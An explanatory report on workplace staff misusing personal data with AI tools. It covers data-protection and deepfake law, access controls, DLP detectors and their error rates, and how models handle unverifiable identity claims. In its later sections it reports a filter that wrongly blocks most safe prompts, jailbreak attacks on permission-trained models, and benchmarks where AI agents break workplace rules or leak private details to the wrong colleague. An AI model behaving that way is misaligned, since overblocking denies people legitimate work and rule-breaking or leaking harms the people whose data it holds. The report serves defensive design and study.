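Under British law, whether a use is allowed depends on the employer's consent. Section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, which at work normally means the employer. The section also covers procuring the disclosure of data to someone else, and keeping data without the consent of whoever was the controller when it was obtained. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Data Protection Act 2018*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, traces the offence to section 55 of the Data Protection Act 1998.

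Section 170 covers obtaining, disclosing, procuring and retaining personal data, but it does not mention using it. The nurse who opens her neighbour's file fits the section well enough, because she obtains his data without the hospital's consent. The section is harder to apply to the teacher who sets out to humiliate a pupil if the school gave him the photograph and approved the image tool. A prosecutor could argue that the school consented to uploads only for school work, or that an AI tool's guess about someone is new personal data which the user has obtained without consent. Both arguments are plausible, but a reviewer should not treat section 170 as a general ban on misuse.

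Its defences help careless staff more than malicious staff. Defendants can avoid conviction if they prove they reasonably believed the controller would have consented had it known the circumstances. The doctor with the personal chatbot account might argue this about her patient's letter, but a clear written ban on such tools would make it hard to show that her belief was reasonable. Other defences cover the prevention of crime, legal duties, the public interest and journalism.

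Section 171 forbids people to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified it. AI has made re-identification much easier. A doctor who asks a chatbot to work out which local patient an anonymised case report describes may therefore commit an offence if the chatbot succeeds, even though she was entitled to read the report. Researchers who test how well the data was de-identified have a defence if they meet several conditions, including notifying the controller or the regulator within 72 hours where feasible.

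### Purpose, and the employee who sets his own

The GDPR deals with purpose more directly than any of these criminal statutes. Article 5 requires a new purpose to be compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) lists factors for judging this: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for the person concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. A school that took a class photograph for its newsletter could probably also put it in the yearbook. Using the photograph to train a face-recognition lock for the front door would be much harder to defend, because few parents would expect it and biometric data has special protection. Consent or a specific law can sometimes justify a new purpose that fails this test.

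When employees use data for their employer's purposes, the employer is the controller, even if one department made all the decisions. According to European regulators, an employee who uses the data for his own purposes becomes a controller himself, with a controller's legal duties. He then needs his own lawful basis, as well as a further exception if the data concerns health, and he must usually tell the person what he is doing. A teacher who wants to humiliate a pupil cannot meet these conditions, nor can a nurse who looks at records out of curiosity. The employer may share responsibility if weak security made the abuse possible.

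A reviewer should therefore find out what purpose a request served and whose purpose it was. If a manager orders a search through staff records, the search is the company's act even if it is improper, but a clerk who runs the same search for gossip is acting on her own.

### How much data, and to whom

Article 5 of the GDPR also requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Lawyers call this data minimisation. The closest American equivalent is the "minimum necessary" standard in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum the task requires.

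The standard's exception for treatment is narrower than people often assume. It covers disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, and requests by one. A family doctor can therefore send a cardiologist the whole file rather than the minimum, which is sensible because nobody can be sure in advance which old symptom will matter. The exception does not apply when the same doctor sends the file to an AI company's chatbot to draft a letter, even one to the cardiologist, because the company is not a healthcare provider. The standard also applies to internal uses, so a hospital must decide which groups of staff need which kinds of information.

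For American schools, the main law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). A school may show a pupil's records to a teacher without parental consent if it has determined that the teacher has a "legitimate educational interest" in them. It may share records with an AI company under the same exception if the company performs a service that the school would otherwise use its own staff for, handles the records under the school's direct control, and uses them only for the purpose they were shared for. A teacher's personal chatbot account would almost certainly not meet these conditions.

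FERPA protects class photographs less than it protects grades. A school can designate photographs as "directory information", which it may release without consent unless a parent has opted out. The school may then be able to print a pupil's photograph in its newsletter, but the designation does not permit a teacher to use the photograph to degrade the child. FERPA is a condition of federal funding that applies to schools, not to individual teachers, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue to enforce it.

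### Outputs that are illegal in themselves

Producing some outputs is a crime even when the user held the source material lawfully and sent it to an approved tool. US federal law defines child pornography to include an image that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Lawfully owning the original, such as a school photograph, is no defence to making the new image. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 similarly forbids making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse also covers realistic images.

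The law on sexual images of adults varies more. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalises publishing an intimate deepfake without consent, or threatening to do so, but not merely making one. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making such an image and then making it public, where serious harm is likely. In England and Wales, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has itself been an offence since early 2026. A manager in London who makes a sexual image from a colleague's staff photograph and keeps it to himself would therefore commit a crime. The same conduct would not be a crime under the US federal Act, though it might be under state law, and the EU directive leaves the matter to each member state.

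Where no law forbids making a fake sexual image of an adult, prosecutors have to rely on how the offender obtained or handled the data. For example, the Attorney General's list of the charges Kamnik admitted includes unlawful use of a computer, unlawful duplication and misapplication of entrusted property, but no offence of making such an image.

Denmark's Supreme Court considered its first case on artificially made child abuse material on 15 October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026). A 31-year-old man from Randers admitted making 36,209 wholly artificial images with AI and distributing them online, but denied that this was a crime. The criminal code covered depictions "or the like" of persons under 18, and his lawyer argued that this did not include AI images of people who merely looked like children.

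The court disagreed and upheld an 18-month sentence, according to B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026). It held that judges sentencing for possession or distribution should disregard whether the people shown are presumably fictitious. The trial court had imposed 15 months in January 2025, of which he would have served only three, and an appeal court had then increased the sentence.

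The defence argument had some basis. A bill in the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, proposed to extend the offence to computer-generated material, including material made with AI. Legislators do not usually extend a law to conduct it plainly covers already, though they sometimes amend one to spell out what they think it means. Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, records that parliament tightened the law in May 2025. That was too late for this case, because the charge in Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), the trial court's judgment, concerned images the man possessed in November 2023.

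The same charge describes the images as fictitious, so the ruling does not concern photographs that anyone held for work. Still, a teacher who altered a real pupil's photograph would find it even harder to argue that no child was involved. The ruling binds only Danish courts, and because Denmark has opted out of EU criminal legislation, it is a poor guide to what the directives require elsewhere.

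### Professional codes

Professional codes cover conduct that may not be a crime. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them not to access a patient's information without a legitimate reason. A doctor could not defend himself by saying that the hospital's computer system let him open the record. In England, the Teachers' Standards require teachers to treat pupils with dignity and to observe proper boundaries, in and out of school. A mocking, non-sexual AI picture of a pupil may not be a crime, but it would be very hard to reconcile with those standards.

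HR staff have the weakest codes of the three groups. The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the British professional body for HR, can discipline its members, but people can work in HR without joining. For many HR officers, a reviewer can therefore apply only the employer's policy and general law.

### An HR officer with sickness records

Suppose an HR officer at an EU company is responsible for a twelve-person team's sickness records, which contain dates, doctors' certificates and some diagnoses. The company collected the records to administer sick pay and help people return to work, and it has approved an AI tool for use with them under a suitable contract. The officer asks the tool for four things.

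| Request | Entitled to open? | Serves the purpose? | Data needed | Recipient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total each person's absences | Yes | Yes | Dates, and perhaps a marker for protected absences | Approved | Lawful |
| Draft an adjustment plan | Yes | Yes | What the employee can and cannot do | Approved | Lawful |
| Guess who is pregnant | Yes | No | None | Approval does not help | Health data with no lawful basis |
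| Rank staff for dismissal | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Approved for sickness administration, perhaps not for this | Unlawful if it penalises protected absences |

She passes the entitlement test every time, and an access log would show four ordinary sessions with the same file.

Even totalling absences can require more than the dates. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Brown v Rentokil* (1998) that dismissing a woman for absences due to pregnancy-related illness is sex discrimination. If the officer removes every reason for absence, the totals will include days that the company must not hold against anyone in a dismissal. Leaving the reasons in could prevent this, but it would send twelve people's diagnoses to a tool that only has to add up days. It would be better for the officer to mark the protected days herself and send the dates with those markings.

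The adjustment plan is for an employee with a back injury, and EU law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. The dispute is over how much medical detail to give the AI tool. A reviewer with medical training might argue that including the diagnosis would improve the plan, because some back injuries heal in weeks and others never do. A privacy officer would answer that "no lifting over five kilos until March" is all the tool needs. The privacy officer usually has the stronger argument, though an unusual condition might justify sending more.

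No version of the pregnancy guess looks acceptable. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact may deserve the same protection as the fact itself, so the company cannot excuse the guess on the grounds that it held only absence dates. Employers can protect pregnant staff from hazardous work without guessing, by assessing hazards for everyone, and their special duties towards a particular woman generally begin when she tells them she is pregnant. Planning maternity cover is a better reason to guess, but past leave figures for the whole company would serve that purpose without singling anyone out. The company is the controller of this processing if the officer asked on a manager's orders, but the officer is the controller if she asked only out of curiosity.

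Reviewers disagree most about ranking staff for dismissal. Redundancy is a legitimate part of HR work, and some employers lawfully count attendance when they choose whom to dismiss. One reviewer might accept a ranking that left out absences linked to pregnancy or disability. Another would say that staff gave the company their certificates to get sick pay and support, and that using them to choose whom to dismiss is incompatible with that purpose, whatever the company leaves out. The factors in Article 6(4) favour the stricter view, because the data is sensitive and the consequences for the employee are severe. However, a company could reasonably argue against that view if it had told staff from the start that attendance would count.

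Even the lenient reviewer should be wary of letting the tool produce the ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a computed score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If a manager simply dismissed the three people at the top of the list, the ranking would come close to being such a decision, even though a human signed the dismissal letters.

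In the United States, HIPAA excludes employment records that an organisation holds as an employer, so even a hospital's sickness files on its own nurses generally fall outside it. No general federal rule restricts employers to using records for the purpose they were collected for. But federal disability law requires employers to keep certain medical information confidential, and discrimination law forbids them to dismiss a woman because she is pregnant. The guess about pregnancy might therefore break no federal law until somebody acted on it, whereas in the EU the company would already be in breach when the tool produced the list.

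## Limiting what staff can reach and what they can paste into an AI tool

The HR officer could put all four requests to the AI tool because the company had given her the whole sickness file and approved the tool for it. An employer can narrow both permissions in advance. Access controls determine which records an employee can open. Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data and warns the user, blocks the transfer or logs it when someone is about to send the data out of a controlled system, for example by pasting it into a chatbot. Both can run without anyone judging the employee's intent, which makes them quick and cheap but limits what they can stop.

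### Access by role, by case and in an emergency

Most organisations start with role-based access. An administrator defines a role, such as ward nurse or payroll clerk, gives it permissions, and assigns it to each employee who does that job. A new nurse then has the right permissions on her first morning. But roles are broad. If a hospital lets all its nurses open every patient's record, a nurse can read her neighbours' records even if she isn't treating them.

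Tying access to a current case narrows it further. A hospital system might open a record only if the nurse is working on the patient's ward or the doctor has an appointment with the patient. A police database can require an incident number before each search. An officer like Kamnik, who took driver's licence photographs to make deepfakes, could invent a number or use one from an unrelated incident, but a supervisor could then compare the search with the incident.

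However, staff lists tend to lag behind changes in who is treating whom. Nurses cover other wards at short notice, and unconscious patients arrive without appointments. A hospital cannot let a locked record delay treatment, so it needs an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass". The clinician types a reason, the record opens at once, and the system marks the entry for later review. A curious nurse can lie about her reason, but the hospital can then question her about the false statement. The override is useful only if it is rare, because if the ward lists are so poor that nurses need it ten times a shift, they will type "patient care" every time and a reviewer will learn nothing from it.

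Staff should also lose access to personal data once the purpose for holding it has ended. Article 5 of the GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Other laws often require hospitals and employers to keep records for years, so they may have to move old files to an archive that few people can open. They also need to find copies, because a sickness file that an HR officer uploaded to an AI tool may still be in her chat history after the company has deleted the original.

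### Old permissions and new search tools

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search an organisation's files and emails to answer a question. According to Microsoft, every prompt runs with the permissions of the person who typed it, so Copilot can show people only what they could already open. This protection depends on the existing permissions being right, and an organisation may not have checked them for years.

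Suppose a deputy head saved a spreadsheet of child protection concerns in a shared folder in 2019 and, in a hurry, gave all staff access. Nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. If a teaching assistant now asks the school's AI assistant what the school knows about a pupil's family, she may receive a summary of the spreadsheet. She has not bypassed any control, and she may not have been prying. The permission was wrong from the start, but it did little harm while the file was hard to find.

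The remedy is to correct file permissions before switching on the search tool. Collab365's *Microsoft blocks sensitive Copilot prompts to stop accidental data leaks* reports that Microsoft now lets administrators find documents with loose permissions and fix them in bulk. Employers can also label files as confidential and exclude them from Copilot's answers. According to Microsoft, this exclusion covers files stored in two of its cloud services and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. An excluded file can still be cited under an answer, so a file name that includes an employee's name and the word "redundancy" could reveal the file's main point.

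Photographs are harder to contain than records because schools take them to show to people. A school can keep the full set, with names attached, in a folder that only office staff can open, and give each teacher only the pictures of her own class. An outside photographer may hold portraits of every pupil so that parents can reorder prints. The school's contract can limit who opens them, forbid any AI editing that the order does not need, and set a date for deletion. A school can also require staff to photograph pupils only with its own cameras. These limits make it harder for one person to collect pictures of hundreds of named children, though they cannot recall pictures already printed in a newsletter.

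### Training permissions into the model

An organisation can enforce permissions outside the AI model by withholding from it any document the user may not open. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to build the check into the model itself. They attach permission labels to the user, the documents and any tools the model can operate, and place the user's labels in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user cannot edit. They then train the model to write out, before it answers, which permissions the request needs, which the user has, and whether they match. If any are missing, the model refuses.

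The training examples cover users with the right labels, users with the wrong labels, and members of the public with no labels. In one test the labels were subjects, so a user with permission for chemistry might ask a question about biology. In others they were document titles. The researchers trained three fairly small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on five sets of questions and tasks.

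The models refused users with the wrong permissions, or none, nearly 100% of the time. The researchers also tried to get around these refusals, for instance by citing experts or demanding an unusual style of answer. These attacks succeeded in at most 0.27% of cases when the user had the wrong permissions. An earlier method, SudoLM, failed almost completely with such users on the smallest model, even without an attack. However, the new method was weaker on that model when the user had no permissions, and one attack succeeded about 9% of the time.

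The training affected some kinds of permitted work more than others. Accuracy on phone commands, such as reading or sending a message, stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training, but one model scored 57% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 67% after ordinary training. A hospital would probably still want to withhold forbidden records from the model, because a model cannot reveal a record it never received.

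The method does not address a permitted user with a bad purpose. Its rule compares the labels a request needs with the labels the user has, and does not include the user's reason for asking. The doctor in a boundary dispute with his patient holds every label for her record, so the model would find a match and help him embarrass her. The hospital could add a label for purpose, but if the doctor set it himself, he could falsely choose "treatment". A label taken from the task open on his screen, such as a discharge letter, would be harder to fake, though he could still open that task and type an unrelated request.

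### Scoring what an authorised user could do with the data

Permissions are usually all or nothing, but the harm a person could do depends on what the permitted screen shows. Harel, Shabtai and colleagues proposed a "misuseability weight" in *M-score* (2012), with insiders who have legitimate access particularly in mind. The M-score is a single number for the damage that someone could do with the table of data in front of him. Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, gives the formula as

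M = n^(1/x) × the highest value of [min(1, S) ÷ D] in the table.

Here n is the number of records the user sees. S is the sum of the sensitivity weights in one record, capped at 1. Experts set the weight for each value. D is the number of people in the full database who share that record's identifying details, such as job, city and sex, so a record that could belong to any of ten people counts a tenth as much as one that could belong to only one. The employer chooses x, which must be at least 1. The score is proportional to n when x is 1 and hardly depends on n when x is very large.

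Eng discusses an invented table of seven medical records without names. A doctor wants to share four of the records with a colleague at another clinic, and all four patients are lawyers in Edmonton.

| Patient | Disease and medication | S | S after the cap | D | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 49 | HIV, antiretrovirals | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Man, 70 | High blood pressure, a statin | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
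| Woman, 29 | Flu, paracetamol | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Woman, 29 | Flu, paracetamol | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.32 |

The highest record score is 0.5. The M-score is 4 × 0.5 = 2 when x is 1 and falls to 1 when x is 2. It approaches 0.5 as x grows. Sharing all seven records would raise the score to 7 at x = 1, partly because they include the only male lawyer in Calgary, whose D is 1.

Eng criticises the score for using only the highest-scoring record, which means a table with one very sensitive record and nine trivial ones scores the same as a table with ten very sensitive records. Eng also objects that there is no obvious way to choose x, and that the score ignores what people can learn without identifying a record. For example, anyone who knows that a certain female lawyer from Edmonton is in the table can tell that she had flu, because both records that could be hers show it.

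The weights depend on who is asked. Harel and colleagues preferred to have experts compare items in pairs, which is slow when there are many items. *OCEAN* (2013), which adapted the score to public databases in Delhi, instead asked 62 people what they would refuse to share with everyone. About 82% would withhold their home address, but only 14.5% would withhold their full name. The score's inventors were mainly concerned with damage to the organisation, and patients might well rank a diagnosis differently from hospital managers.

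An employer can use the score to limit exposure in advance. *Dynamic sensitivity-based access control* (2011) proposed using it to set the clearance a user needs for each set of database rows, so that only revealing queries need higher clearance. Vartanian and Shabtai, in *TM-Score*, extended the idea to text. They objected that DLP products try to keep data from unauthorised people but ignore the sensitive material an authorised person gradually accumulates. Their score is a running total. Shabtai and Elovici (2014), in *Misuseablity Analysis for IT Infrastructure*, explain that the difficult part is working out how much of each document is new to the reader.

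In the kinds of misuse discussed here, the person misusing data often looks at less of it than a colleague doing legitimate work. If a nurse looks up only the 49-year-old man, because he lives next door, the M-score is 0.5 whatever the value of x. A colleague who opens all four records to treat the patients scores 2 at x = 1. A running total would help against someone who copies a whole database, but it might miss a case like that of Derr, the Pennsylvania police officer, whose alleged improper checks averaged around two a month.

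### How DLP software recognises data

Data loss prevention (DLP) software examines the content of data when someone tries to move it. It mainly uses pattern matching, exact matching, fingerprinting and trained classifiers. Microsoft's Purview, a widely sold set of data protection tools, offers all four.

Pattern matching looks for text in a known format, such as the digits of a credit card or US Social Security number, often with a related keyword nearby. In exact matching, the employer supplies a list of real values, such as its own patients' numbers, in hashed form (scrambled so that nobody can easily read them back). The software applies the same hashing to what the user sends and looks for a match. Microsoft recommends exact matching for known patients, customers and employees because it raises fewer false alarms than pattern matching.

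Document fingerprinting detects completed copies of a standard form. The employer uploads a blank discharge form, for example, and the software stores a hash of its word patterns. It can then recognise completed copies because the printed wording is the same for every patient. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, an employer can choose how much of the text must match, such as 30%. Requiring a closer match flags fewer unrelated documents but misses more completed forms. Microsoft warns that at the strictest setting, saving a file in a newer format can prevent a match.

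An employer can train a classifier on genuine documents of one kind, such as disciplinary letters, so that it recognises others of that kind even if they share no fixed wording. The product's built-in classifiers are less tailored to any one workplace, and Microsoft cautions that they do not cover every relevant term.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Card numbers, national identity numbers, email addresses | Facts with no fixed format, such as a diagnosis |
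| Exact matching | People on the employer's own list | People not on the list, and descriptions without the listed details |
| Fingerprints | Completed copies of a known form | Retyped facts, image-only and password-protected files |
| Trained classifiers | Documents that resemble the examples | Short or unusual text, and subjects outside the training |

Most of these methods miss paraphrased information. The sentence "the headteacher's wife has lost the baby" contains no number, name or form, yet everyone in the village would know who it was about. With images, software can read the text in a scanned identity card and check it for patterns, but a class photograph may contain no text.

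### How often the detectors are wrong

The main measures of a sensitive-data detector are recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. No independent test of Purview's checks on AI prompts seems to have been published, so the best evidence comes from tests of similar tools.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had checked by hand. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, found 97% of the documents containing Social Security numbers. Google's DLP service found 93%, Amazon's service found 77%, and Microsoft's Azure language service, which is separate from Purview, found only 70%, although the numbers' fixed format should make them easy to detect. Seven of the 11 kinds of sensitive information that the researchers recorded could not be detected by any of the four tools.

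Presidio did much worse on less tidy information. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, it found 2% of partial identifiers and 7% of disguised ones. It also found only 7% of the most sensitive items, whereas two large language models found 74% and 77%. This suggests using language models for indirect descriptions, but patterns are still useful. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* cites another study in which several language models did worse than simple patterns at finding Social Security numbers.

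False alarms can be just as troublesome. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio masked every sensitive date, but about seven in eight of the dates and times it masked did not need masking (a precision of 0.13). A patient's note with the dates removed may be useless for working out when a drug caused a rash. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only a quarter of Presidio's flags were correct, because it flagged mathematical notation as personal identifiers.

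These tools make mistakes partly because they rely on the form of the data. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's service treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive, regardless of context. Better use of context would help a detector distinguish a patient's telephone number from the hospital switchboard's, but it would not show why a nurse wanted the number.

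### Where the check takes place and what happens next

An employer can check data on the device, in the browser, on the network or inside the AI application. Software on a work laptop can detect a file being copied or pasted, whichever program the employee uses. A browser control can also inspect text typed into a web page. Microsoft (2025) presents its browser control for typed prompts as a complement to its device-level checks on pastes and uploads.

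Coverage can be patchy, according to the documentation for Edge for Business, Microsoft's workplace browser. As of June 2026, Microsoft's list of outside AI services and similar apps that employers could control this way on company-managed Windows computers had 21 entries, including the consumer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but not Anthropic's Claude. When an employer blocks a listed service, it can also stop staff from opening that service in an unprotected browser on the same computer. On computers the company does not manage, the policies cover only approved work applications, and only while the employee uses a work profile rather than a personal or private one.

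A network check can cover many devices at once, but not a phone on its own mobile connection. Some companies instead send all approved AI requests through a gateway, a server that inspects each request before passing it to an outside provider. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a payments company, where each use of AI has its own rules. Its designers acknowledge that detection is probabilistic and that the gateway reduces exposure but may still let some sensitive data through.

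Checks inside the AI application come last. Microsoft began previewing a control on Copilot prompts in November 2025, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025), and Collab365 has since reported its general release. Copilot does not answer a prompt that contains a type of data the employer has chosen to block, such as passport numbers. But the control checks only text typed into the prompt and, according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, cannot scan files uploaded with it. An employee blocked from typing one patient's details could therefore still attach a spreadsheet containing the details of 500 patients.

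The employer must also decide what a match should trigger. Logging shows the employer how often staff send sensitive data without interrupting their work, but the data still goes out. The default policy for Copilot prompts starts with logging, which Microsoft calls simulation mode. A warning gives a careless employee a chance to stop, though a determined one can click past it. Redaction removes the sensitive parts and sends the rest. The payments company's gateway can also replace those parts with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer, so a letter about "Anna Berg" comes back with the right name. This hides the customer's details from the AI provider, but a malicious employee would still get an answer containing them. Blocking keeps the data from reaching the provider, but it also prevents legitimate work that depends on sending it.

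### Four prompts from one nurse

Suppose a hospital runs all four detection methods on every prompt its nurses type. Exact matching looks for a patient number, or for a full name with a date of birth. One nurse sends the following prompts on different days.

She pastes in her own patient's discharge summary and asks for a version he can understand. The next day she does the same for another patient, after deleting his name, date of birth and patient number. Later she looks up the man next door, types in his liver test result without his name, and asks whether he is an alcoholic. Finally, she asks for an anonymous note telling a former patient that the whole street knows about her abortion. The table shows what each method would probably do, given how it works.

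| Prompt | Patterns | Exact matching | Fingerprint | Trained classifier | Proper use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Yes, in an approved tool |
| Summary without identifiers | Perhaps, because of other dates | No flag | Flag | Flag | Yes, in an approved tool |
| Neighbour's test result | No flag | No flag | No flag | Perhaps | No |
| Hostile note | No flag | No flag | No flag | Perhaps, if trained on threats | No |

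The software flags both honest prompts and may well miss both abusive ones, because honest work tends to involve whole documents, with their numbers and standard headings, while someone can pry or be cruel with only a fact or two. If the nurse had pasted in the neighbour's full laboratory report, the detectors would have flagged it, but for the same reasons as the discharge summary. A manager reading the alerts could not have told the two apart without checking whose patient the neighbour was.

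DLP is much better at telling destinations apart. The hospital can allow patient data in the AI tool it has a contract for and block it everywhere else. The discharge summary then reaches the approved tool but not a public chatbot, as it should. Copilot has a similar setting that stops it from using a sensitive prompt in an outside web search but still lets it answer from the organisation's own files. These rules work because the software can reliably detect where data is going, but they would also let the neighbour's full report into the approved tool.

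Access controls would protect the neighbour more. If the hospital tied access to current cases, the nurse would have had to give a false reason before seeing his result. The controls would not protect the former patient, whose record the nurse opened properly while caring for her. The nurse may be working from memory when she asks for the note, in which case closing the record after the patient's care ended would make no difference.

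### What blocking costs

Making detectors stricter to reduce missed cases can quickly lead them to block many safe prompts. *SafeGPT* (2026) tested several filters on small sets of invented prompts. A filter that used only patterns missed 20 of 60 prompts containing personal data, while SafeGPT, the researchers' own stricter system, missed 18. On a second set, drawn from healthcare, finance and other business settings, SafeGPT caught about two thirds of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 78.6% of the safe ones (22 of 28, inferred from the published percentages). The researchers had deliberately set it to overblock to protect company secrets, and the samples are too small to predict rates elsewhere. Still, ward staff would soon stop using an AI tool that rejected most ordinary requests.

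Microsoft warns customers that false positives take up investigators' time, obstruct work and reduce trust in the product. They can also harm patients by delaying a discharge letter until a doctor has time to write it by hand. Acting only when a prompt contains several sensitive items reduces the number of alerts. This makes sense against bulk leaks, but it can miss a nurse who is curious about one person.

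Blocking may also push people on to their own devices. Saving time was a common reason for using unauthorised tools in the Wolters Kluwer survey, and a clumsy filter on the approved tool gives staff the same reason. The documented gaps in browser controls show that switching devices is easy, but the tests did not measure how many people do it. An employer can lower the risk by offering an approved tool that handles patient data well and linking to it from the warning shown on public chatbots. Without that alternative, a doctor with a letter to finish can photograph the screen with her phone and upload the picture, and the hospital's access log will show only that she opened her own patient's record.

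## How an AI model should answer when it cannot check who is asking

If that doctor uploads the patient's picture to a public chatbot, the hospital's filters and permissions no longer protect them, and what happens next depends on how the model answers. The model has the record, the request and anything the doctor types about herself. It cannot check claims such as "I am her therapist" or "I manage this team". The same words could come from someone lying or from a real therapist with a private grudge.

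Often the user's claim about who they are makes no difference. A simple test is whether the right answer changes depending on whether the claim is true or false. Tidying up a staff rota is harmless whoever asks, and guessing which member of a team is pregnant is wrong even for the team's manager. The claim matters for requests between these extremes, such as a summary of a client's therapy notes, which a therapist may need every week but the client's former husband should never have.

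### What the developers' rules cover

AI companies publish usage policies, which bind their customers, and some also publish documents describing how the model should behave. A therapist can therefore break a usage policy with a request that the model has no reason to refuse.

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all protect people other than the user, but they define violations differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to collect or access private information, such as health data, without permission. It also forbids misusing such information, which covers a therapist who obtained patient notes properly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling them or distributing their sensitive information without their authorisation. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*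 (2024) forbids using personal data without "legally-required consent". Since the law often lets a clinic use its records without asking each patient, this wording does not restrict most honest clinicians. However, a model can rarely tell from one message whether the law requires consent.

Some rules apply whatever the user's job. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. It also bans classifying people by inferring sensitive attributes. A manager who uploads a year of messages and asks which of her staff sounds depressed therefore breaks these rules, even if she really is their manager. If she says she fears one of them may harm himself, her purpose matters because of the safety exception, but the model cannot verify it.

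Lying to an AI model about one's job can itself break the provider's rules. Anthropic forbids users to misrepresent professional credentials, and Google forbids misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas when the aim is to deceive. These rules fairly shift some of the blame to the user who lies, but they do not make the client whose notes that user uploaded any safer.

All three companies also want people to oversee important decisions. Anthropic's requirements are the most detailed. A qualified person must review an AI recommendation about, say, a patient's treatment or a worker's performance before anyone acts on it, and the patient or worker must be told that AI helped produce it. Review can catch the AI's mistakes, but it does little when the reviewer is malicious. Disclosure may be more useful against this kind of misuse, because an employee who knows that AI helped assess her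 can ask what her manager put into it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should follow instructions from users and businesses unless those instructions fall into categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The listed changes cover teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, among other things, but privacy is not mentioned. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully match the document, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests to measure how closely they do.

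### What an employer can tell the model

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of a "developer", a customer that builds its own service on the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. A hospital that builds an assistant for its wards can therefore tell the model who the users are and which tasks to allow. A nurse cannot lift the hospital's restrictions by typing that she has permission. Files she uploads also have no authority by default, so a sentence in one that grants its reader full access does not count as an instruction.

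A hospital's statement about who is using the model is better evidence than a nurse's own, because the hospital hired her and controls her login. But a statement that all users are ward staff doesn't show whether this nurse is treating this patient. The hospital's software could use the ward list to add that information to each request.

It also matters where the hospital puts its rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models as agents on workplace tasks, placing a rule either in the user's request or in a document the agent would come across. On average, the agents broke 4.7% of the rules that users stated and 32.2% of the rules in documents. In a harder version that made the agents more persistent, models differed widely, with GLM 5.3 breaking 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b breaking 89.7%. A hospital that leaves its privacy rules in the staff handbook for an agent to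 find is taking a large and unnecessary risk. However, the test included no rules set by a business with authority over the user, so it does not measure how reliably models follow those.

When several people share an assistant, the model also has to keep track of who may see what. *PiSAs* (2026) tested this with agents directed by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When information reached a user who should not have had it, more than half the time the information was appropriate for the task itself. For example, an assistant could write an accurate report on a pupil's special needs at a teacher's request, then later show the same details to a colleague working on the school trip.

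### One answer for a thousand senders

If two strangers send the same message in the same setting, the model has no basis for treating them differently, so choosing an answer means choosing a policy for everyone who might send that message. Nobody can tell whether a given sender is honest, but one can roughly estimate the mix of senders and compare the effects of each possible answer across all of them.

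The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people upload session notes to a public chatbot and type, "I am her therapist. Summarise these notes and list what frightens her most." 980 are therapists preparing for a session, 16 are impostors, such as former partners who obtained the notes, and four are real therapists who want to hurt a client. Full help saves each honest therapist about half an hour, which counts as 1 point of benefit. Each of the 20 misusers uses the list of fears to do H points of harm to the client.

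Full help then scores 980 − 20H. The model could instead summarise the course of treatment and leave out the list. If this keeps 70% of the benefit and allows 10% of the harm, it scores 980 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.1H, which is 686 − 2H. Refusing scores zero.

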